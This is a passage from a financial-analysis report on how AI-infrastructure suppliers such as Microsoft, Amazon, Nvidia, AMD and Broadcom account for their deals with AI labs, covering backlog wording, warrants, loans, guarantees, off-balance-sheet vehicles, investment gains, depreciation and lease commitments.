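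There is also a more routine explanation for the revised notes. Companies have to disclose the important judgements behind their revenue figures. A change to one contract hardly matters in a backlog of thousands, but when a single customer accounts for nearly half of the total, the chance that its contract will change becomes an important judgement, even if nobody expects a change soon. All three cloud firms signed unusually large contracts, so they may have had the same reason to revise their notes.

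"Variable consideration", also a standard term in ASC 606, covers discounts, refunds, credits, penalties and other things that can change the price. MZ explains it as doubt about how much the customer will take, but that is only one of its possible meanings.

The routine explanation for the wording seems more likely. Microsoft did not say that it was renegotiating a contract or whether the amount might rise or fall, and its backlog was larger in September 2026 than when the warning first appeared. The wording alone is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI will buy less than it has promised.

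There are better reasons to think the commitment could change. OpenAI has promised to spend far more than its revenue, so it can meet its commitments only if it keeps growing fast or keeps raising money. If OpenAI could not afford its minimum purchases, Microsoft, as a large shareholder, would damage its own investment by demanding the full amount. Microsoft would therefore have a stronger reason than an ordinary supplier to accept a smaller or later payment.

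### Who will finally pay

Under ASC 606, a company can count a contract only if it judges that it will probably collect substantially all of the money it is owed. That judgment depends on whether the customer can and intends to pay, not on where the customer gets the money. OpenAI's $138 billion commitment would add the same amount to Amazon's backlog whether OpenAI expected to pay with subscription revenue, a pension fund's investment or Amazon's own $50 billion investment.

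Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have paid or committed $93 billion to OpenAI, less than 14 per cent of the $688 billion that OpenAI has promised to its three main cloud suppliers. At least 86 per cent must therefore come from users, outside investors or supplier investments not yet agreed. The backlog does not show how much each source will contribute, because OpenAI has yet to raise or earn most of the money.

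## Supplier investments, loans, guarantees and share warrants

Suppliers help AI labs and neoclouds pay for computing by buying shares in them, lending to them, guaranteeing their rent, promising to buy computing from them, or giving them warrants, which are rights to buy the supplier's own shares at a set price. Warrants usually reduce the supplier's reported revenue, but the other kinds of support usually leave it unchanged. Outsiders therefore have to look for those in the notes to the accounts and in the contracts that companies file with the SEC.

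### When support reduces revenue

Under the revenue standard, ASC 606, "consideration payable to a customer" includes cash, credits and shares that a seller gives to a customer, or to someone who buys the seller's goods from that customer. The seller must subtract their value from revenue unless it receives a distinct good or service in return, meaning something useful in its own right, such as advertising. Even then, it must subtract any amount it pays above what the good or service is worth, or the whole payment if it can't reasonably estimate that worth. Without this rule, a seller could raise its prices, hand the extra money back to the customer and report higher revenue.

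Accountants apply similar reasoning when a supplier buys shares in a customer. If the supplier pays fair value, roughly the price an independent buyer would pay, it has exchanged cash for an asset of equal value, and its revenue doesn't change. If it pays more, the excess is in effect a discount on what it sells the customer.

Suppose a chip maker sells a lab chips for 100 in cash and supports the lab in one of four ways:

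| Support | Chip maker's revenue | Shares it now owns | Cash it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 20 for shares worth 20 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Pays 20 for shares worth 12 | 92 | 12 | 80 |
| Pays 20 and receives nothing | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Grants warrants worth 20 | 80 | 0 | 100 |

The chip maker keeps 80 in cash in each of the first three rows, but its revenue ranges from 80 to 100 depending on what the lab's shares are worth. The labs have been private, so their shares have had no market price. The best evidence of their value is what other investors paid for the same shares at the same time. Amazon and Nvidia provided up to about two-thirds of OpenAI's $122 billion round, so at least about a third came from others. If those investors bought on the same terms, the two suppliers probably did not overpay. The evidence is weaker if the others invested partly because the suppliers did, as Baker thinks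 happened at Anthropic.

When a contract links an investment to purchases, like those the FTC staff described, accountants have a reason to examine the two deals together. The link does not reduce revenue by itself, but a generous price for the shares could be a discount on the computing.

### Shares in the labs

A supplier's cash flow statement lists its share purchases under investing activities and its customers' payments under operating activities. These figures can be used to calculate the maximum share of Nvidia's total revenue that its investments could have funded. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $177.8 billion for the six months to 26 July, in an unaudited quarterly report. Its revenue in the following three months was $115.8 billion. Over those nine months, it spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares, equal to 20 per cent of its revenue, compared with about 3 per cent a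 year earlier. The true share must be lower, because not every company that Nvidia invests in buys its chips, and those that do also spend money on other things.

It is harder to establish when Nvidia paid for its $30 billion stake in OpenAI. At the end of July, Nvidia still had to make $25 billion of promised share purchases, $18 billion of them by January 2027. Nvidia describes the recipients only as AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies in its note on commitments. According to a Wallstreetcn headline of 3 October, listed under 卜's *英伟达表外承诺飙升至5300亿美元*, Nvidia had completed the OpenAI investment. Nvidia's spending on shares rose by $15.7 billion between July and October, which would fit a final payment to OpenAI, but the money could also have gone elsewhere.

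Amazon first funded Anthropic with $8.0 billion of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), which are now converting into non-voting preferred shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In April 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if certain "commercial milestones" were met, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports. By the end of June it had bought $10 billion of new shares, more than the initial $5 billion.

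According to Cape Fear Advisors' summary, Amazon's quarterly report describes an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more in Anthropic, and a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers computing and expires 30 months after Anthropic lists its shares. The credit milestones therefore depend on Amazon's deliveries rather than Anthropic's sales. As Amazon delivers more computing, Anthropic owes more and can borrow more to pay for it.

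Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to targets for Anthropic's revenue, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Money that arrives only after sales have grown is less likely to disguise a lack of customers. However, Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners in full, and Google is one of those partners, so Google's sales staff could help Anthropic reach the targets. Anthropic redacted the targets from the contracts it filed, along with the amounts of capacity on which Amazon's funding depends.

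The same contracts limit Amazon's stake in Anthropic to 12 per cent. That is well below the usual 20 per cent threshold for significant influence, so Amazon is less likely to have to publish its sales to Anthropic.

Investment announcements often give only a maximum amount. In November 2025, Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 included "a portion" of that money, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Adding the $15 billion to the $30 billion would therefore count some of the money twice.

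### Warrants

OpenAI has committed to buying six gigawatts' worth of AMD's chips, as the technology journalist James notes. When AMD disclosed the deal in October 2025, it said OpenAI had received a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. The warrant vests in stages that depend on both OpenAI's purchases and AMD's share price, and the last stage requires a share price of $600. Meta has a similar warrant.

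OpenAI gives AMD no distinct service in return for the warrant, so AMD deducts the warrant's value from its revenue. Under ASC 606, AMD has to estimate that value on the day it grants the warrant and deduct it as it delivers the chips, provided it expects OpenAI to buy enough to earn the shares. It does not update the estimate when its share price changes. If the price reached $600, the shares covered by the warrant would be worth $96 billion, but AMD's deductions would still reflect the much lower value on the grant date.

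OpenAI could sell the shares and use the money to pay for AMD's chips. The cash would come from stock market investors, while AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company. Even so, AMD already deducts some of the support it gives from its revenue, whereas a supplier that buys shares in its customer at fair value makes no such deduction.

Warrants can also go from customer to supplier. In the quarter to July, Nvidia received warrants to buy shares in public companies and valued them at $824 million, less than 1 per cent of its revenue for the quarter. A seller that accepts warrants as part of the price of its goods counts their value as revenue. Nvidia says it has mostly deferred the benefit, but in its note it does not name the companies or explain what they received in return.

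### Loans

The clearest case of a supplier financing a lab's payments to it is Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, or formal IOUs, from Anthropic in place of the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes for renting Broadcom's equipment. Rijo quotes the signed contract, which Anthropic filed with its registration statement: "in no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash."

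Anthropic does not pay the interest in cash at first either. Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter, at 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent for notes issued during a "Breach Period". If Anthropic repaid nothing for five years, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

When Anthropic pays rent with notes, Broadcom finances all of that rent. Because Broadcom is renting out equipment, the lease standard (ASC 842) applies, and Broadcom can generally record the rent as income before any cash arrives, as long as it will probably collect the money. The ceiling test would miss this financing because Broadcom hands over no cash.

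Anthropic may use much less than the $42 billion limit, but the facility is large compared with the business it supports. James cites estimates by analysts at the bank Mizuho that Broadcom would earn $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. If Anthropic used the whole facility in those two years, it would cover two-thirds of that revenue.

Nvidia normally expects payment shortly after delivery, but it has offered a milder form of credit by giving some customers between 90 days and a year to pay for large data centres. It limits these terms to companies with good credit ratings, which excludes most of the customers that worry critics. ASC 606 lets a seller ignore any interest included in the price if the customer pays within a year, so Nvidia can report the full price of these sales as revenue. In July its customers owed it $63.1 billion, or about 60 days of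 sales at that quarter's rate.

### Guarantees

Under ASC 460, a company that guarantees someone else's debt must immediately record a liability for the fair value of the guarantee, roughly what an insurer would charge for it, even if it thinks it will never have to pay. It must also disclose the most it could have to pay and what would trigger a payment. When a guarantee is part of a sale, the seller treats some of the sale price as payment for the guarantee. If a chip maker sells chips for 100 and includes a guarantee worth 3, it initially records 97 for the chips, although the guarantee might eventually cost it 60.

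A guarantee has little effect on revenue when default looks unlikely. Nvidia guarantees up to $3.5 billion of rent for several neoclouds, which have set aside $712 million to cover part of any loss. Nvidia classes these guarantees as credit derivatives, financial contracts whose value depends on whether someone defaults, and describes their fair value as "not significant".

The Ohio guarantee for OpenAI, capped at $105 billion, is thirty times as large. Nvidia signed it in August 2026, and its filing sets out the terms:

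- Each part generally takes effect when its lease begins. The developer will build the site in nine phases, and the first should be ready in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028.
- Nvidia has to pay after certain defaults by the tenant, an affiliate of OpenAI. It covers only defined parts of the rent and power bills, and the amount should fall over each 20-year lease.
- The guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.
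- In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions.

Nvidia had paid nothing by October 2026 because no part of the Ohio guarantee was due to take effect for more than a year. The lack of payments therefore doesn't show that the risk is low.

The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* describes the contract more broadly, as a residual value guaranty that covers data centre, power and transmission costs. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), Colette Kress said that OpenAI gets the guarantee only once financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way. This condition protects Nvidia from having to rescue a project that never starts. But lenders know about the signed guarantee when they decide whether to finance the site, so it can help the project get financing even before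 it takes effect.

The reported talks about almost $250 billion of Nvidia guarantees for an OpenAI project may have led to the Ohio deal. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts there. At the same cost per gigawatt as the first 4.25, this would add about $94 billion and bring the total to roughly $199 billion. That total is close enough to $250 billion to suggest that the talks were about the whole site, but Nvidia mentions neither the talks nor the larger figure in its note on the guarantee.

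Nvidia's other guarantees must have grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in the three months to late October, when the total reached $118 billion. Kress said the company would remain selective about future financing, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026).

### Promises to buy unused computing

Nvidia also promises to rent computing from some of the neoclouds that buy its chips, and these promises totaled $36 billion in July. A neocloud can stop serving Nvidia whenever it finds a customer who will pay more, and Nvidia's obligation shrinks as other customers use the capacity. Under some conditions, Nvidia also receives a share of what those customers pay. Fortune (2026) reported that Kress described the arrangement as a guaranteed minimum payment.

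This gives a neocloud a minimum income that it can show to lenders. According to Parekh, Nvidia's investments also help by covering the part of a project that banks usually won't finance, and its guarantees make it easier to borrow the rest. Nvidia records the chip sale when it delivers the chips, but has to pay for the computing later, and only if nobody else wants it. The $36 billion runs from its 2028 financial year into the 2030s.

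Computing is a distinct service, so if Nvidia pays a fair price for it, Nvidia records the payments as an expense rather than a reduction in revenue. The payments could reduce revenue in a slump, when the promised price might exceed the market price and Nvidia might be paying for servers it doesn't need. Nvidia separately lists another $29 billion of cloud services for its own research, which suggests it wants the $36 billion of capacity mainly to support its customers.

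It has also signed $20 billion of data centre leases itself. It expects to transfer them to other companies before the leases begin in its 2028 and 2029 financial years. If it can't find anyone to take them, it will owe the rent for about fifteen years.

Some press totals combine these customer commitments with unrelated ones. 卜 puts Nvidia's "off-balance-sheet guarantees" at $530 billion, up from $184 billion a quarter earlier. That figure matches the sum of all the future obligations in Nvidia's notes, and more than half of it is for supplies that Nvidia has agreed to buy:

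| Nvidia's obligations in its July 2026 report (unaudited) | Amount | Does it support customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, manufacturing and other supplies | $279bn | No |
| Cloud services for its own research | $29bn | Only if the seller also buys its chips |
| Data centre leases for its own use | $25bn | No |
| Share purchases | $25bn | Partly |
| Buildings and equipment | $8bn | No |
| Promises to buy computing from neoclouds | $36bn | Yes |
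| Leases to hand over to others | $20bn | Yes |
| Guarantees, including Ohio | $108.5bn | Yes |

The last three rows add up to $164.5 billion, matching the tally by The Information that Parekh cites. The article's headline, *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, is misleading because $105 billion of the total supports a site for OpenAI. Excluding that amount, Nvidia's guarantees and other commitments come to $59.5 billion.

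The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Nvidia could safely take on more than $1 trillion of obligations, 卜 reports. It expects Nvidia to earn $450 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in the year to January 2028. But that profit depends on strong chip sales, and customers are most likely to default when demand for computing, and therefore for chips, is falling. Investors were already worried about the neoclouds in October 2026, when shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15 to 20 per cent in a week and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15 per cent, according to Parekh.

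Kress has said Nvidia could sell its chips to someone else if a partner changed its plans. But Nvidia is becoming more dependent on the labs as a group. Fortune reports that she expects them to account for about a quarter of its business next year, compared with about 15 per cent of data-centre revenue in 2026.

### Companies set up to own the chips

Anthropic also rents chips from AI XPV Platform, a company set up for this purpose. The company borrows from investors to buy racks of Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the debt with Anthropic's rent. Epoch AI puts the debt at $34.5 billion, with Broadcom supporting $30 billion of it. Cape Fear Advisors, working from other companies' filings, puts the debt at about $35 billion and Broadcom's share of support at about $29 billion.

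The cash comes from outside lenders, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, rather than from suppliers. But Broadcom's support helped the company borrow most of it at a lower interest rate. Epoch AI stresses that investors lent the other $4.5 billion without any such protection, which shows that some were willing to rely directly on Anthropic's promise to pay. This is evidence that the purchase did not depend entirely on supplier support, though the unprotected loans make up only 13 per cent of the debt.

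A supplier that controlled such a company could sell chips to it and record the revenue before Anthropic had paid any rent. ASC 810, the standard on consolidation, is meant to prevent this. It applies to "variable interest entities", a category that includes companies whose owners have put in too little money for them to operate without other support. A firm must consolidate such a company, even if it owns no shares in it, when it has both

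1. the power to direct the activities that most affect the company's results, and
2. a duty to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the company.

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* reports that Google sells the chips and owns part of Anthropic, Broadcom designs the chips and guarantees the debt, and Apollo sponsors the company that buys the chips. Broadcom seems to meet the second condition, since it could lose billions if Anthropic stopped paying. Whether it meets the first depends on who would then decide what to do with the chips. Apollo's role as sponsor suggests that it has more of that power than Broadcom, but the contracts would have to confirm this.

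If Google had to consolidate the company, it could no longer count its chip sales to the company as revenue, and would instead record Anthropic's rent over five years. If nobody in the supply chain consolidates the company, the seller can record the full price of the chips on delivery.

In July, Nvidia also held $3.3 billion of equity-method investments in infrastructure financiers. It could lose up to $4.7 billion on those that count as variable interest entities, including money it has promised but not yet paid. Nvidia has concluded that it does not need to consolidate these entities, so any chips they buy from it count as ordinary sales.

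### Three items in Microsoft's notes

Customers owed Microsoft $3.7 billion under financing arrangements, according to the notes in its audited annual report for the year to June 2026. The notes also list $27.8 billion of receivables from helping suppliers buy server components and $11.3 billion restricted under an agreement with a supplier, but neither amount is customer financing.

The $27.8 billion relates to companies that sell to Microsoft. In such arrangements, a large buyer typically obtains scarce parts, supplies them on credit to the manufacturers that build its servers, and then buys the finished servers. Microsoft could lose money if a manufacturer failed, but it receives equipment from the arrangement, not cloud revenue. The $11.3 billion also concerns a supplier, so it does not help anyone pay for Azure.

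Microsoft's customer financing totalled $3.7 billion, about 1 per cent of its revenue for the year. That figure probably excludes its largest known credit to an AI lab, the $6.0 billion that OpenAI owed it in June, because that debt consisted of unpaid bills and exceeded the financing total.

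## Profit, depreciation and lease commitments

A cloud firm that owns part of an AI lab can profit both by selling the lab computing and by recording a gain when the value of its stake rises. The gain isn't revenue, so tests of revenue don't detect it, but at Amazon it was nearly twice a quarter's operating profit. Profit also depends on when a firm counts the cost of its servers, and much of the cost of the current building boom does not yet appear in any firm's results.

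### Gains on stakes in the labs

Operating profit is a company's revenue minus the costs of its business. Net profit also accounts for interest, tax and any gains or losses on investments. If a lab's shares become more valuable, the investor's net profit rises but its operating profit doesn't change.

Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI, so it normally records a share of OpenAI's losses. To calculate its profit or loss on the investment, Microsoft works out what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at the values in OpenAI's own books, then records the change in that amount over the period. OpenAI's market value is not used. Microsoft does not simply apply its 25 per cent stake, because it would not receive exactly a quarter of the assets if OpenAI closed down.

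An investor can still record a gain under this method when the lab sells shares to someone else. Suppose an investor owns 30 per cent of a lab with net assets of 10, so the investor's share of those assets is 3. The lab then raises 40 from new investors, which reduces the first investor's stake to 25 per cent. The first investor's share of the net assets, which are now 50, rises to 12.5. Accountants call the increase of 9.5 a dilution gain, and the investor records it even though it has received no cash and the lab has gained no customers.

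Microsoft reported that OpenAI's losses reduced its own net profit by $3.1 billion in the September 2025 quarter. In October 2025, OpenAI's recapitalisation gave Microsoft a large dilution gain. For the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion before tax on OpenAI, after a loss of $4.8 billion the year before. Both annual figures are audited.

The equity method also partly offsets Microsoft's sales to OpenAI. If OpenAI buys another $100 of computing from Microsoft and earns nothing from it, Microsoft's revenue rises by $100 and OpenAI's loss grows by $100. A simple 25 per cent share of that loss would take $25 off Microsoft's net profit. Operating profit includes the sale but not the $25 loss. The same is true of the adjusted net profit that Microsoft also publishes, which excludes its gains and losses on OpenAI.

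Firms with smaller stakes normally record their shares at market price or, if there isn't one, at cost, adjusted when similar shares sell at a new price. A funding round can therefore create a gain for existing shareholders. A supplier that takes part in the round helps set the price at which it revalues the shares it already owns.

Amazon (2026) reported $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic for the March 2026 quarter and $53.4 billion of other income, mainly from Anthropic, for the June quarter. The total of $70.2 billion is more than the $51.4 billion of operating profit that all of Amazon's shops, advertising and data centres made in the same six months. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) cautioned in *Amazon postQ* that the June quarter's unusually large earnings per share should be read with these gains in mind.

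Alphabet gained $99.03 billion in the June quarter on its stakes in Anthropic, SpaceX and other companies, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). It then lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings in the September quarter. These totals do not show how much came from Anthropic.

The table compares growth in the two kinds of profit. The quarterly figures are unaudited.

| Firm and period | Gains and losses on stakes, before tax | Operating profit | Net profit |
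|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | $6.5bn gain on OpenAI, after a $4.8bn loss | +21% | +31% |
| Amazon, June quarter 2026 | $53.4bn gain, mainly on Anthropic | +43% | +244% |
| Amazon, September quarter 2026 | No comparable gain, after a $9.5bn gain on Anthropic | +61% | −2% |
| Alphabet, September quarter 2026 | $8.7bn loss on all shareholdings, after a $10.7bn gain | +30% | −24% |

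Amazon's 61 per cent is flattering, because a legal settlement and redundancy costs had reduced its operating profit a year earlier.

Microsoft's net profit grew by 31 per cent for the year, or 22 per cent excluding the effect of OpenAI. The 22 per cent figure still includes a $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic that Microsoft (2026) recorded in the June quarter. If Microsoft paid its usual 19 per cent tax on that gain, removing it lowers growth to about 20 per cent. Roughly a third of the headline growth rate therefore came from changes in the recorded value of Microsoft's investments in the two labs.

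Excluding gains and losses on shareholdings can also make profit growth look better. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026) reports that a loss on shareholdings reduced Alphabet's net profit by $6.7 billion in the September quarter. Adding that back, and removing the previous year's gain at the same tax rate, turns a 24 per cent fall in net profit into a rise of about 24 per cent.

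Operating profit is therefore the better guide to a cloud business. By Amazon's figures, AWS earned $17.8 billion of operating profit in the September quarter, or 39 per cent of its sales, up from 35 per cent a year earlier. Google Cloud's operating margin rose from 24 to 36 per cent. But operating profit does not show where customers got their money, because a lab's payment counts the same whether it came from a supplier's investment or from users' subscriptions.

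### When a server becomes a cost

A cloud firm pays for a server when it buys it, but records the cost over the server's useful life, the period it expects to use the machine. The portion recorded each year is called depreciation. The chip maker records the whole sale as revenue on delivery. Wang and Chen (2026) note in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that Nvidia had $75.2 billion of data-centre revenue in one quarter in early 2026. Nvidia's customers will record the cost of those chips over several years.

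Suppose a cloud firm buys servers for 60 and rents them to a lab for 20 a year. Power and other running costs come to 4 a year. The firm could expect the servers to last six years or only three:

| | Six-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from the lab, each year | 20 | 20 |
| Running costs | 4 | 4 |
| Depreciation | 10 | 20 |
| Operating profit or loss, each year | 6 | −4 |
| Cash flow in the first year | −44 | −44 |
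| Value in the accounts after three years | 30 | 0 |

The servers, the customer and the cash are identical in both columns, but one firm reports a profit and the other a loss. If the lab leaves after three years and nobody else wants the servers, the first firm has to write off the remaining 30, which turns its earlier profits of 18 into a total loss of 12. The second firm will have lost 4 a year, also a total of 12, so assuming a longer life only delays when the loss is reported.

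The delay also affects the profit of the whole supply chain. If the chips cost their maker 20 to produce, it earns 40 in the first year, and the cloud firm with the six-year assumption earns 6. Their combined reported profit is 46, although the lab has paid only 20. If the two suppliers were one company, it would spread the production cost of 20 over six years and report a profit of about 12.7. So while purchases keep growing, suppliers together report some of their profit before the customers who rent the machines have paid for it, even if no supplier has financed anyone.

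### Microsoft's spending and its depreciation

Microsoft spent $115.9 billion in cash on property and equipment in the year to June 2026, more than three times the $34.3 billion of depreciation it counted as a cost that year. The cash figure leaves out $24.6 billion of assets it obtained through finance leases, which are similar to buying on credit. At the end of the year it also owed $26.7 billion for purchases, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier.

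Microsoft's depreciation rose by 56 per cent during the year, while its revenue rose by 18 per cent. In Intelligent Cloud, the segment that included Azure, the direct costs of providing services grew by 44 per cent and revenue by 30 per cent. The segment's operating profit still rose by 28 per cent because its other expenses grew by only 7 per cent.

About three-quarters of Microsoft's capital spending in the September 2026 quarter went on short-lived assets such as processors, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. If the same share applied to the year's $115.9 billion, Microsoft bought roughly $87 billion of short-lived equipment and $29 billion of longer-lived assets. It depreciates servers over two to six years, and at that time depreciated buildings over as much as 15. Using the longest of those periods, these purchases will add about $16 billion a year to its costs. If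 the servers last only four years, the figure is about $24 billion. The difference is nearly 5 per cent of Microsoft's operating profit for the year.

A change in assumptions can also raise a firm's reported profit. Since July 2026, Microsoft has assumed that its data centres and offices will last 25 years instead of 15, BTW Media reports. A concrete building may well last that long, and the new estimate does not apply to the chips inside it. Microsoft had $182.7 billion of buildings and improvements at cost in June. Spread evenly, that is about $12 billion of depreciation a year over 15 years and about $7 billion a year over 25, so the change could add around $5 billion to annual operating profit. The actual effect will differ, since some of these assets have shorter lives or belong to leases. Comparisons with the previous year will still show some profit growth that comes from the new assumption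 and not from customers.

In *Item 1A Risk Factors* of its 2025 annual report, Alphabet warns that experience with its equipment, new technology or changes to its network plans could alter its estimates of useful lives. This matters more for AI chips than for most machinery, because chipmakers release better models so often that an old chip may still work perfectly when few customers want to rent it.

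### Cash

Free cash flow, the cash from a firm's operations minus its spending on property and equipment, does not depend on the useful lives a firm assumes for its assets. Amazon's operations produced $168.3 billion in cash in the year to September 2026, but its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, down from plus $14.8 billion a year earlier. Amazon expects capital spending to rise from $128 billion in 2025 to $220 billion in 2026, though this includes spending on robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

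Alphabet's capital spending in the September quarter was $51.4 billion, or 121 per cent of its operating cash flow. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion and that the company raised $12.4 billion by selling shares and $28.7 billion by selling notes. Microsoft had $67 billion left after capital spending in the year to June.

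Lucent's operations were using up cash before its customers failed. Amazon's and Alphabet's are not, but this is weaker reassurance than it seems because operating cash flow leaves out what cloud firms spend on servers. Lucent sold its equipment, so the cost of making it reduced operating cash flow, whereas a cloud firm keeps its servers and rents them out, so their cost is recorded under investment. A cloud firm could therefore build data centres that nobody would need in five years and still report excellent operating cash flow today. Free cash flow, which subtracts that investment, is a more useful warning for cloud firms, although it will also be negative at a healthy firm that is building quickly for real customers.

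### Leases that have not begun

Cloud firms also rent many of their data centres. Under ASC 842, the US accounting standard on leases, a tenant records a liability for future rent, and a matching asset for its right to use the building, when the landlord makes the building available. A tenant that has signed a 15-year lease on a data centre the landlord is still building therefore records no liability yet, but discloses the lease in a note to the accounts.

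In June 2026, Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet started, mainly for data centres. This was nearly three times the $114.4 billion of rent it still had to pay on leases already running. The new leases will begin between its 2027 and 2033 financial years and last from one to 20 years. Some depend on conditions that have yet to be met, and Microsoft does not say how many.

The next table compares backlog with leases that have not yet commenced. Oracle's figures, the oldest, come from its report for November 2025. Alphabet's come from its September 2026 report, as summarised in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), and cover leases for energy as well as data centres. Only Microsoft's lease figure comes from audited accounts.

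| Firm | Leases not yet commenced | Backlog | Leases as a share of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $329.1bn | $678bn | 49% |
| Oracle | $248bn | $523bn | 47% |
| Alphabet | $130.5bn | $567.7bn | 23% |

Rent is only one cost of providing the service, so a low percentage does not mean that the backlog will be profitable. Microsoft had also committed to pay $194.1 billion for other purchases, mostly related to data centres. These include take-or-pay contracts, under which it must pay for capacity even if it does not use it. Adding construction and debt brings its contractual obligations to $743.8 billion, more than its entire backlog. Alphabet has purchase commitments of $924.4 billion, though some of these, such as those for video rights, have little to do with renting computers.

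Alphabet has also promised up to $98.5 billion to support other companies' data centres and power equipment, for instance by paying if a tenant does not. This resembles Nvidia's support for its customers' landlords. Rijo reports that Google also owns a minority stake in one of its customers, the joint venture Crux AI. Crux AI has signed a $16.8 billion contract, which makes up 3 per cent of Alphabet's backlog.

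How a firm classifies a lease can change its reported capital spending. A lease that covers most of a building's remaining life is generally a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in the capital spending figure it gives investors. It leaves out other leases, called operating leases. If a building is expected to last 25 years instead of 15, a 15-year lease covers only 60 per cent of its life instead of all of it. Microsoft's new estimate of how long its buildings will last therefore moves many future leases into the operating category. BTW Media reports that this cuts the company's expected capital spending for calendar 2026 from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, although Microsoft's plans have not changed. The lower figure is therefore not a sign of weaker demand.

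An operating lease reduces a firm's operating profit more than a finance lease would, because all of the rent counts as an operating cost. Part of the cost of a finance lease counts as interest, which does not reduce operating profit. Microsoft recorded $2.5 billion of interest on finance leases in the year to June.

### Meta's Hyperion

Some firms arrange for another company to own the data centres they use. Meta did this in October 2025 for Hyperion, a campus in Louisiana that was expected to cost about $27 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 per cent of the joint venture that is building it, and Meta owns 20 per cent. The venture raised much of the money by selling bonds, and Meta will rent the whole site. Meta builds data centres mainly for its own services, so Hyperion is an example of this arrangement rather than of cloud revenue.

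Meta does not consolidate the venture, so the buildings and the debt stay off its balance sheet. Because Meta has money at risk in the venture, whether it must consolidate depends on who controls the venture's main decisions. The same rule applies to companies set up to own chips.

The lease terms Meta published when it announced the deal show how much risk it kept. The initial term is four years, with options to extend. Under ASC 842, a tenant counts the rent for an extension only if it is reasonably certain to stay, so Meta's eventual lease liability could cover just those four years. But Meta also gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves during that time and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed amount, it may have to pay the venture, up to a cap. A tenant includes such a payment in its lease liability only if it will probably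 owe it.

The guarantee could make leaving expensive for Meta, which helps explain why lenders would finance a $27 billion campus on the basis of a four-year lease. The lease figure alone makes the commitment look short and easy to end. To estimate what Meta has at stake, an analyst has to combine the rent, the guarantee and the 20 per cent holding, which appear in different parts of its disclosures.

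### Whether the leases outlast the customers

Microsoft's backlog has an average duration of 2.3 years, while its existing finance leases have an average of 13 years left. This comparison exaggerates the mismatch because the backlog includes many short subscriptions to office software. In early 2026, an analyst asked about the similar gap between the backlog and the six-year life of Microsoft's servers. Microsoft replied that most of its contracts for AI processors already covered the hardware's whole useful life, according to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

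If a lab has to pay for six years and the servers last six years, Microsoft recovers the cost of the servers as long as the lab can pay. The contracts give less assurance about the cost of the buildings, because a data centre on a 20-year lease will need at least three sets of six-year servers, and customers for all of them, and the current contracts cover only the first set.

Oracle is more exposed. Its leases that have not yet started run for 15 to 19 years, while OpenAI's $300 billion contract lasts about five, according to press reports. If OpenAI left at the end of that contract, Oracle would still owe about ten years of rent or more on a building it had leased for OpenAI. It might find another tenant at a good price, since electricity connections are scarce and a building with power can hold new chips. But if demand for AI had fallen, other cloud firms would be looking for tenants too.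 Alphabet's annual report also warns that in a downturn the company might "have excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy".

Lease commitments are better evidence of a firm's expectations than its executives' forecasts, because the firm will have to pay the rent even if the forecasts are wrong. Microsoft's $329.1 billion in lease commitments is a serious sign that it expects demand to last, and it knows far more than outsiders do about how customers use its servers. But a cloud firm that signs a very large contract with an AI lab has to find buildings for it, so one promise by OpenAI can add to Microsoft's backlog, its leases and its chip orders. Treating these as separate evidence of demand would count the same promise three times.

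## The AI labs' own accounts

A cloud firm's accounts show what an AI lab paid or promised to pay it, but not where the lab got the money. The lab's own accounts show both, so they are the most direct evidence of who is paying for the computing.

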